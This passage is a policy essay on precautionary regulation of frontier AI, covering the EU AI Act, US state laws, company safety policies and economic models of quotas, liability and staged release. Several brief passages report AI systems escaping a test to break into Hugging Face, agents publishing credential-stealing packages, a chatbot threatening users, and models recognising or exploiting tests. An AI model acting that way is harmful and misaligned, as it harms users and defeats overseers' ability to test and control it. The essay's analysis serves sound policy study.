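The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties, unless it can show that the model does not pose systemic risks. Nobody has to show that the model has a dangerous capability. This clearly reverses the burden of proof, but the reversal is mild because the model can still go on sale.

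The computing used to train a model is easy to measure but only a rough guide to the model's danger. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's Code warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, although lawmakers had only the few most advanced in mind. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every year, then three years later a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 operations using an eighth as much computing, well below the threshold. The threshold can therefore lead regulators to wrongly restrict ordinary models and approve dangerous ones.

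The Act has remedies for both errors. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it, and can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists advises the Commission, and met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On paper, this is the part of the Act best able to keep up with new knowledge, but it requires officials who understand the latest models. The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and complained that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

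### Harms to rights and loss of control

The European Union's AI Act protects fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, as well as health and the environment, the usual subjects of the precautionary principle. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content among the possible systemic risks.

Loss of control over a model fits the older doctrine fairly well if the feared result is death or injury, because scientists disagree about how likely it is and better research could reduce the uncertainty. Harms to rights are harder to fit. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman's study of the draft Act, contrasted these harms with the scientifically measurable threats of physical harm covered by EU health and environmental rules.

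The contrast is partly overstated, because many harms to rights can be partly measured. If hiring software selects 30% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified female applicants, a statistician can detect the gap, and a regulator could reasonably act on early signs of it. The precautionary principle helps when facts are missing, but it doesn't help with disagreements about values that no experiment can settle, such as how much privacy a person should give up for a safer workplace.

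Gasiola and colleagues think the Act can handle both. In their interpretation, lawmakers first weigh the possible harm to rights against the purpose of the system. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce or accept the remaining risk, taking into account the burden on companies and regulators. This is a sensible reading, but it describes ordinary proportionality applied to a severe harm and gives no special weight to doubtful evidence.

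### Learning from incidents

Regulators can revise their rules only if they hear about problems. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but lawmakers wrote the definition of "serious incident" for AI systems with a specific purpose. The definition covers death or serious injury, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

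The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test, may not meet any of these conditions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by a legal research institute, explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines do count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office but did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of software written in the Ruby language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details.

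The duty is also uncertain for models used only inside a company, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI argues that the duty applied anyway because a model that OpenAI did release also took part. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI could more easily have argued that it had nothing to report. A precautionary law should gather reports of near misses before a disaster happens, but this one does so only if companies and judges interpret it broadly.

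### The advisers' statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). They argued that traditional guard rails are no longer enough for AI and urged the EU not to compromise its existing laws, some of which the Omnibus had postponed less than four months earlier.

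The advisers accepted that low-risk applications could move faster, but wanted stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for AI that is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Economists' work on the value of waiting supports the emphasis on reversibility, since a reversible mistake does less harm. The advisers also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, which would address the Act's main weakness on evidence.

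Human oversight can be much weaker than it sounds. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by a small non-profit, describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has forty minutes to check an AI system's ranking of 200 applicants. She can change any placement, but she has 12 seconds for each name and cannot see what the system left out. A rule that requires only a human with the power to intervene would count her review as a safeguard.

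### American state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, but several states have passed their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that is current to June 2026, covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, among others. All three require large developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models for catastrophic risks and take steps to reduce those risks.

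These duties apply before any harm occurs, but only to very large harms. The American bills define a catastrophe by thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Unlike the EU rules, they do not cover large-scale manipulation or violations of rights. The developer produces the evidence. Illinois requires an outside evaluation, but California and New York dropped this requirement from their bills and ask developers only to disclose whether they used one.

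The stricter proposals failed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer state bills includes this "kill switch" requirement. CSIS observes that the bills that became law mostly match what companies already do, so complying costs little, but the laws also add less protection than their subject suggests.

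The rules on reporting incidents are the least precautionary part of California's AI law. LawAI found that three of the four types of incident that developers must report require physical harm that has already occurred. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The fourth type, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. After the Hugging Face break-in, California's governor ordered officials to propose a wider definition of a reportable incident.

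### Government testing before release

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a government to test and approve every frontier model before release, although the EU requires this for a new sweetener. Under the AI Act, developers run the tests and send the results to the AI Office. The Commission can evaluate a model itself but does not have to do so before the model goes on sale.

The US government came close to adopting a stricter system in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the White House was considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, this would have applied the strong form of the precautionary principle, even though the administration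 generally opposes AI regulation. The order issued in June made compliance voluntary.

Under that approach, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, can test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Government testers can examine dangers that companies cannot easily assess, such as those involving classified information. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, and a bad result does not by itself prevent a release.

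The government used a much blunter measure on 12 June, when it used export control rules to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The rules let it restrict the models quickly without an AI safety law. However, a citizenship test is a poor substitute for assessing what a model can do or how its users are likely to behave.

### Does international law already require regulation?

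Governments usually treat AI regulation as a choice. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges them to act against the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. There is some chance that AI could cause human extinction, although experts do not agree how large it is.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not use this uncertainty as an excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible.
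3. Human rights law requires states to protect the right to life, including by taking action against threats to it.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk.

The argument is weakest where it moves from uncertainty to a legal duty. In the beef hormones dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" toward this, but their case concerned seabed mining. Even if the principle is binding, the Rio Declaration's version concerns environmental damage and lets a state reject measures that cost too much.

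The threshold of evidence is also very low. Druzin and colleagues rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", which is true of almost any disaster people can describe. EU judges require more than a purely hypothetical risk before an authority may act, so it would be odd if weaker evidence obliged every state to act. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. The survey is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how such a catastrophe would happen or how probable it is.

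Human rights courts have mostly dealt with more definite threats. The European Court of Human Rights traditionally asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to life. In 2024 it ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, which shows that judges will consider slow, global dangers. But climate scientists agree on what causes warming and can estimate its effects, while AI researchers have no comparable consensus about the risk of human extinction.

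The argument also faces practical obstacles. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States, which has ratified it, denies that the treaty applies to US actions abroad. Companies in these two countries develop most of the leading models. The argument also does not settle how much regulation would be enough. Druzin and colleagues object that the AI Act does not directly address the risk of extinction, but companies that sign the Code of Practice now have to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and a government could claim that this fulfils its duty.

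The argument is more convincing as a limit on the excuses governments can give for inaction. A government that has signed the Rio Declaration would be inconsistent if it refused even cheap precautions against AI only because scientists had not yet proved the danger.

### Safeguards for dangers that companies could not rule out

Some of the clearest examples of precaution in AI come from companies. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that linked stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having established that the model could give substantial help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It did so because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers and more than 100 security measures, many meant to prevent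 theft of the model.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having reached the "High" threshold for biology.

In both cases the company acted before any known harm and placed the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. The precautions were much milder than a ban, since both products went on sale and most users lost little. Steel's efficiency test, which favours the adequate measure with the smallest drawbacks, supports this approach. The filters can still block legitimate questions from biologists, and outsiders could not easily check whether the safeguards were strong enough.

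### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

A company can also revise its policy much more easily than a parliament can change a law. Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on risk.

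Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that its tests had often left unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that a company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone.

Sunstein's objection that a precaution may itself increase the danger can be correct when one AI company stops development alone. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% if a careful and a careless company both continue, 6% if only the careless one does, and 1% if both stop. The careful company then increases the risk by stopping alone, although both stopping would reduce it. But if its progress was making its rival hurry, stopping alone might instead reduce the risk to 3%, and the objection would fail. Nobody has good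 estimates of these numbers, and a company that earns money by continuing has a reason to prefer the ones that favor continuing.

Every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. If they all accept it, none of them will pause, which is a strong reason for governments to set common rules rather than rely on voluntary promises.

Critics made the change a public issue in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, November 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers ranged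 from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should do.

The critics are right that a promise to pause has little value if a company can withdraw it when pausing would put it behind competitors. But they have not shown that a pause by Anthropic alone would make a disaster less likely. Anthropic reasonably revised the policy because it was uncertain about its thresholds, but its own reasoning about Claude Opus 4 implies that it should be more cautious when it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous.

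California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to explain any important changes, but it largely lets them decide what those frameworks contain. If a developer removes a commitment from its framework and publishes its reasons, the state can no longer enforce it.

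## Regulating frontier AI early without blocking innovation

If governments write strict rules for frontier AI now, the rules may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for better evidence, they may act too late to prevent serious harm. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" and warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The main reason not to wait, given in the first edition (2025), is that it may be impossible to reduce the risk after a sudden leap in capabilities.

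Evidence may not improve with time. According to Bengio and colleagues, reliable testing before release has become harder because more models can distinguish a test from real use or exploit flaws in the test.

### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, wants "permissionless innovation", which would let companies experiment freely unless someone made a compelling case that an invention would cause serious harm. Society would deal with other problems as they arose. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that a precautionary default stops people from learning by trial and error and creates different risks, because society forgoes innovation and growth. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly wrote in 2019 that "speculative concerns" should not hold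 back AI's concrete benefits.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the underlying argument in 1988. In a passage that Reason magazine quoted, he called precaution "trial without error" and objected that people cannot act at all if they must first know how an action will turn out.

Early rules may also address the wrong dangers. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that existing risk rules suit older AI systems that analyse large data sets but suit generative models poorly. It recommends separate rules for specific applications. Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) adds that risk management cannot prevent harm nobody can foresee, so some harm is inevitable while society learns.

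Rules for specific applications would work well for software that reads X-rays, because a regulator can count its mistakes. They would do much less to stop someone from using a general-purpose model for a cyberattack, since criminals don't follow any industry's rules.

The argument for waiting that best fits frontier AI appears in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an essay by an engineer who writes as "prof serious". The essay warns that restrictions can prevent the experiments that would show whether they are necessary, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify them. Europe's limits on growing genetically modified crops had partly this effect. The essay adds that engineers may build a rule into their designs, where it can be harder to undo than the law, and that established companies may welcome rules that keep out competitors.

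But prof serious does want governments to act. The essay proposes an observatory that would study how people use AI, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and alert authorities that could act quickly. Near misses could justify action before anyone was hurt.

Such an observatory could work well against fraud or faulty software, where harm builds up case by case. It could not recall a dangerous model that people had already downloaded, or help much if the first serious incident was a catastrophe. It would also need data that companies have little reason to hand over voluntarily, so even this proposal probably requires some early regulation.

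### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and his colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

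Their 15 proposals include registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them, while the UK and the US federal government had adopted one each. American states have since adopted some of the proposals.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence will not arrive by itself:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.
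- Written warnings can hurt a company in court, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about documenting dangers.
- Some harms are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler biases in how it describes them remain.
- A good safety record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

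If each launch had a 5% chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed 63% of the time.

They also compare today's demands for evidence before regulating AI with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that such demands can be a delaying tactic, but some people who make them today are sincere, and they may be right that a particular rule needs more evidence.

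California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar demand in September 2024, when he vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He also commissioned an expert study, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report argued that evidence includes simulations, tests and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. The report recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and incident reports, and a focus by lawmakers on the danger AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines.

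The evidence changed quickly after the veto. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI expected that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats.

Bommasani had also been lead author on an article that Casper and colleagues criticised for setting a high standard of evidence. Yet both groups want governments to collect more information now, and they disagree mainly about when a government should restrict what companies develop or release.

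Casper and colleagues consider the burden of making a few extra companies register their models practically negligible. That is reasonable for a registration form, but an independent risk assessment can take months and delay a release. Thresholds that exempt small developers reduce this problem.

### Does frontier AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle would let a regulator consider just the worst outcomes, but only if four conditions are met. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

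The first condition, that there are no reliable probabilities, clearly holds for the most extreme dangers. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study in which the 25th and 75th percentile forecasters' estimates of such risks differed by a factor of about 100. The condition does not hold for AI-assisted fraud, where regulators can count cases.

The outcomes must also be realistic. In the 2026 incidents, models broke into real computer systems during tests, so some loss of control is realistic. Human extinction would require much more to go wrong, and researchers disagree about how plausible those further steps are.

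The third condition is that people care relatively little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. This is where the case for a general halt is weakest, because patients care a great deal about new treatments. Suppose a halt delays by two years a treatment for a disease that kills 500,000 people a year. It could then cost a million lives. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the halt saves more lives on average only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

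1 million / 8 billion = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000

This test is harder to pass than it looks, because nobody can measure such a small change in the risk. It also requires the regulator to estimate probabilities, which Gardiner's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Finally, the rule requires an option that avoids the unacceptable outcomes. Halting development alone is not such an option for a country or a company, because other developers could still cause the catastrophe. Anthropic made this argument about a company stopping alone when it dropped its commitment to pause.

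A single country has more influence over sales than over development. If it requires tests before release, foreign companies must comply to sell there. Such tests may also make patients wait only a few weeks, so they come closer to meeting the third condition. But they don't guarantee an acceptable outcome either, so regulators still have to estimate how much the tests would help.

### Comparing the designs

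Regulators can choose among several designs, and the least restrictive ones are often good at producing evidence.

| Design | What it restricts | What people learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Very little | Test results, incidents and near misses | Companies avoid looking for problems |
| Staged release | Who can use a model at first | Harms that appear among early users | Rare harms appear only later |
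| Capability triggers | Models that pass a danger threshold | What a model can do before release | Tests miss a capability |
| Sandboxes | The size and length of a trial | How one product works in practice | The product has too many uses to try |
| Hard quotas | Development beyond a fixed level | What happens below that level | The regulator sets the wrong level |
| Strict liability | Nothing in advance | How much harm a product has caused | The company cannot pay |
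| Ban until safety is shown | Development itself | Only what research on weaker systems can show | Nobody agrees on what counts as proof |

A disclosure rule that covers only the dangers a company knows about gives it a reason not to look for others. Requiring companies to run certain tests removes much of this incentive. Casper and colleagues also suggest letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that unusually careless companies risk losing lawsuits.

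With staged release, a company gives access to a small group first and expands it if nothing goes wrong. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a release to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. With 30,000 users, the chance is 95%, and the fault harms about three people, compared with 10,000 if the company had released the model to 100 million people at once. Staged release is less useful against criminals, who can wait for the general release, but it can give defenders time to repair weaknesses that the model could exploit.

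A capability trigger requires safeguards only once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Regulators can use computing power to decide which models to test, and test results to decide which to restrict. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for the first step because a mistake there mostly causes extra paperwork. Suppose 100 models exceed the threshold, five are dangerous and testing each model costs €1 million. If the tests work, regulators find the five dangerous models for a total of €100 million, or €20 million each, and the other 95 can go on sale without further restrictions. The tests are the weak point of this approach, especially if models can recognise when they are being tested.

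### Sandboxes for general-purpose models

A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial under a regulator's supervision. In 2016, Britain's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology, based on clinical trials of medicines. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

Kaivanto's signal-detection model explains the appeal of small trials. A small trial limits the damage from a wrongful approval, so the regulator can wait and monitor the product instead of banning it, while learning more about the product and how bad each possible mistake would be.

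But Kaivanto doubts that this works for a general-purpose model, which has too many uses, including careless and malicious ones, for anyone to list all the harms. Users can combine it with other tools, run it on their own computers and send it across borders. A successful trial of a hiring tool is therefore weak evidence about the other uses of the model it is built on. He leaves open whether another theory could justify sandboxes for such models. Sandboxes could still be useful for testing one dangerous capability at a time, which requires a much shorter list of harms.

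Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, finds practical problems with sandboxes even for ordinary high-risk systems. Participation is voluntary, and companies may see little reason to apply because the sandbox can't relax the law for them and completing it doesn't create a presumption that their product complies. They may also worry about confidential information. If national authorities interpret the Act differently, companies may choose the most convenient country.

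### Slow adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which recommends adopting a risky technology slowly, also shows how slow that might be. In their model, an industry should adopt AI when

extra output now > chance of a disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × resulting loss

The loss includes the damage AI does after a disaster and the output the industry could have produced with the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their numerical example that there is a 20% chance a disaster will eventually happen, after 20 years on average. They assume that half of the industries using AI then can't switch back to the old technology, and that the damage each year is one to five times their output. They also assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year.

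If AI improves by 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a disaster with more capable AI does more damage. Their formula implies that the safest industries should begin adopting AI after about 18 years at the slower rate and 9 years at the faster one. AI that improves faster should therefore start spreading sooner but take longer to reach the most dangerous uses.

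These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If every industry could switch back after a disaster, each should adopt AI as soon as it was better than the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that rules can't prevent misuse, and accept that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent it. AI has spread much faster than it does in the example. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues.

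The model is more useful as an argument for keeping adoption reversible. For example, schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm pupils' education. A school that keeps its textbooks, and teachers who can work without AI, can switch back more easily.

A tax on AI that is the same for every industry would not necessarily slow the most dangerous uses first. If disinformation is profitable for social media companies but damages democracy, those companies may adopt AI early despite the tax.

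### Hard quotas

Koh and Sanguanmoo study the development of a technology instead of its adoption. In their model, a company learns about the danger as its research advances, but the regulator cannot see what it learns or predict how quickly it will learn. They look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case, whatever the company's way of learning turns out to be. They assume that:

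- nobody can undo development;
- the company never prefers less development than the regulator would with the same information, for example because it bears only part of any harm;
- taxes can't depend on whether the technology later proves harmful.

The best rule is then a fixed fee for taking part, with no further tax until development reaches a set limit, where it must stop. The fee raises money without affecting how far a participating company wants to go, and the company can still stop early if it gets bad news. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", when the company is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would prefer to stop.

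A simple example shows how much a quota can matter. Suppose that developing a beneficial technology to level x is worth x to both society and the company. If the technology is harmful, society loses x², and the company bears one-fifth of that. If the chance of harm is p, the best level is

for society: (1 − p) / 2p

for the company: (1 − p) / 0.4p

Suppose the chance of harm is 10% at first, and the regulator counts only benefits and harms, not tax revenue. She sets the quota at 4.5, the best level for society. Early in development, the company learns something that changes its estimate. The table shows the expected result for society with no limit, with the quota, and with a tax of 0.72 per level. Without the new information, the tax would also have led the company to stop at 4.5.

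| Company's new estimate of the chance of harm | Best level for society | Level the company prefers | No limit | Quota | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 47.5 | −67.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 8% | 5.75 | 28.75 | −39.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10% (no change) | 4.5 | 22.5 | −30.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 3.75 | −3.4 | −3.4 | 0 |

Without the quota, good news makes the result worse, because the company becomes more confident and develops the technology far beyond the best level for society. The quota prevents this, although it stops development too early when the news is very good. It doesn't help when the news is bad, because the company then prefers to stop below the quota but still above the best level for society.

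In this example, the tax does at least as well as the quota in every row. Koh and Sanguanmoo prefer the quota because a tax can fail badly if the company learns differently, for example if the first sign of danger would be a serious accident. Each stage without an accident could then make the company just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue, although society would be better off if it stopped. In their model, the resulting losses have no upper limit. A regulator who thinks this pattern is unlikely could reasonably prefer the tax.

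Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator should adjust a quota as she learns more, but only in response to her own evidence. The company's assurances should not affect it, because the company always has a reason to sound optimistic. If the regulator's scientists establish that the chance of harm is 5%, she can raise the quota in the example to 9.5. A regulator without expert staff would have to leave the quota where it was and forgo some benefits.

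For frontier AI, the quota could be a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Like the AI Act's threshold, it would become outdated as developers learned to build more capable models with less computing power, so the regulator might have to lower it even if her view of the danger had not changed. The theoretical model also has only one regulator and one company. If a company in another country can develop beyond the quota, the regulator no longer controls the worst case.

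### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. The government doesn't have to decide in advance which models are too dangerous. A developer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to find cheap ways of preventing them. AEI expected a new EU directive to introduce strict liability for high-risk AI, but in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive.

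Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company with assets of €10 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost €1 trillion. The expected harm is €10 billion, but the most the company can expect to lose is

0.01 × €10 billion = €100 million

It therefore has little financial reason to spend more than €100 million on preventing the disaster, although society would gain from spending up to a hundred times as much. Mandatory insurance would help only up to the amount insured. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. Liability can supplement safety rules for frontier AI, but it can't replace them where the worst losses far exceed what any company could pay.

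### A ban until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.

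The statement is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, since development stops by default until there is a case for safety. But it is narrower than a ban on AI. Hospitals and scientists could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialised ones. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, the statement resembles a quota just below superintelligence that regulators could raise as they learned more.

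Irreversibility is the best reason for such a ban. If people could not regain control of a superintelligent system, they would be unable to correct a mistake, whereas they could still build the system later if they waited. As in Arrow and Fisher's model, waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime, so a ban would need to come with a great deal of safety research.

Wildavsky's objection applies here too, because nobody can test a superintelligent system without building one. Researchers could study weaker systems, but some dangers might appear only above the limit. The statement also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus. A small group could keep the ban in place indefinitely if consensus meant near-unanimity, but if it meant a simple majority, the ban could end while many experts still expected a catastrophe.

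The ban would also have to cover every country able to build such a system. Governments would need to agree on how to recognise dangerous development and inspect one another's data centres. Otherwise, countries that complied would give up the benefits of superintelligence and remain exposed to the danger.

### Measured effects on innovation

There is very little direct evidence on how AI rules affect innovation. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and most of the duties for high-risk systems have not started. Eguiluz and Laukyte argue that the EU's approach can turn apparent burdens into competitive advantages, but the Draghi report on European competitiveness warns that too much regulation may hold back the EU's digital economy. Neither claim is based on measured effects of the AI Act.

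Research on other rules gives some indication of what could happen. Studies cited by Ahern found that investment in financial technology companies tended to rise when a regulator introduced a sandbox. This may be partly because governments that set up sandboxes are also friendlier to new companies in other ways. Policymakers have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition, and each sandbox directly helps only the few companies that take part.

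Liability may have a larger effect. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed that product liability might be extended. Patents are only a rough measure of useful inventions, and the figure does not measure how many of the lost implants would have been safe. But the finding suggests that uncertainty about a future rule can discourage innovation before the rule applies to anyone.

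The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties lets researchers collect better evidence. They can record investment, product launches and incidents before the duties begin in December 2027, and then compare industries the rules cover with similar ones they don't.
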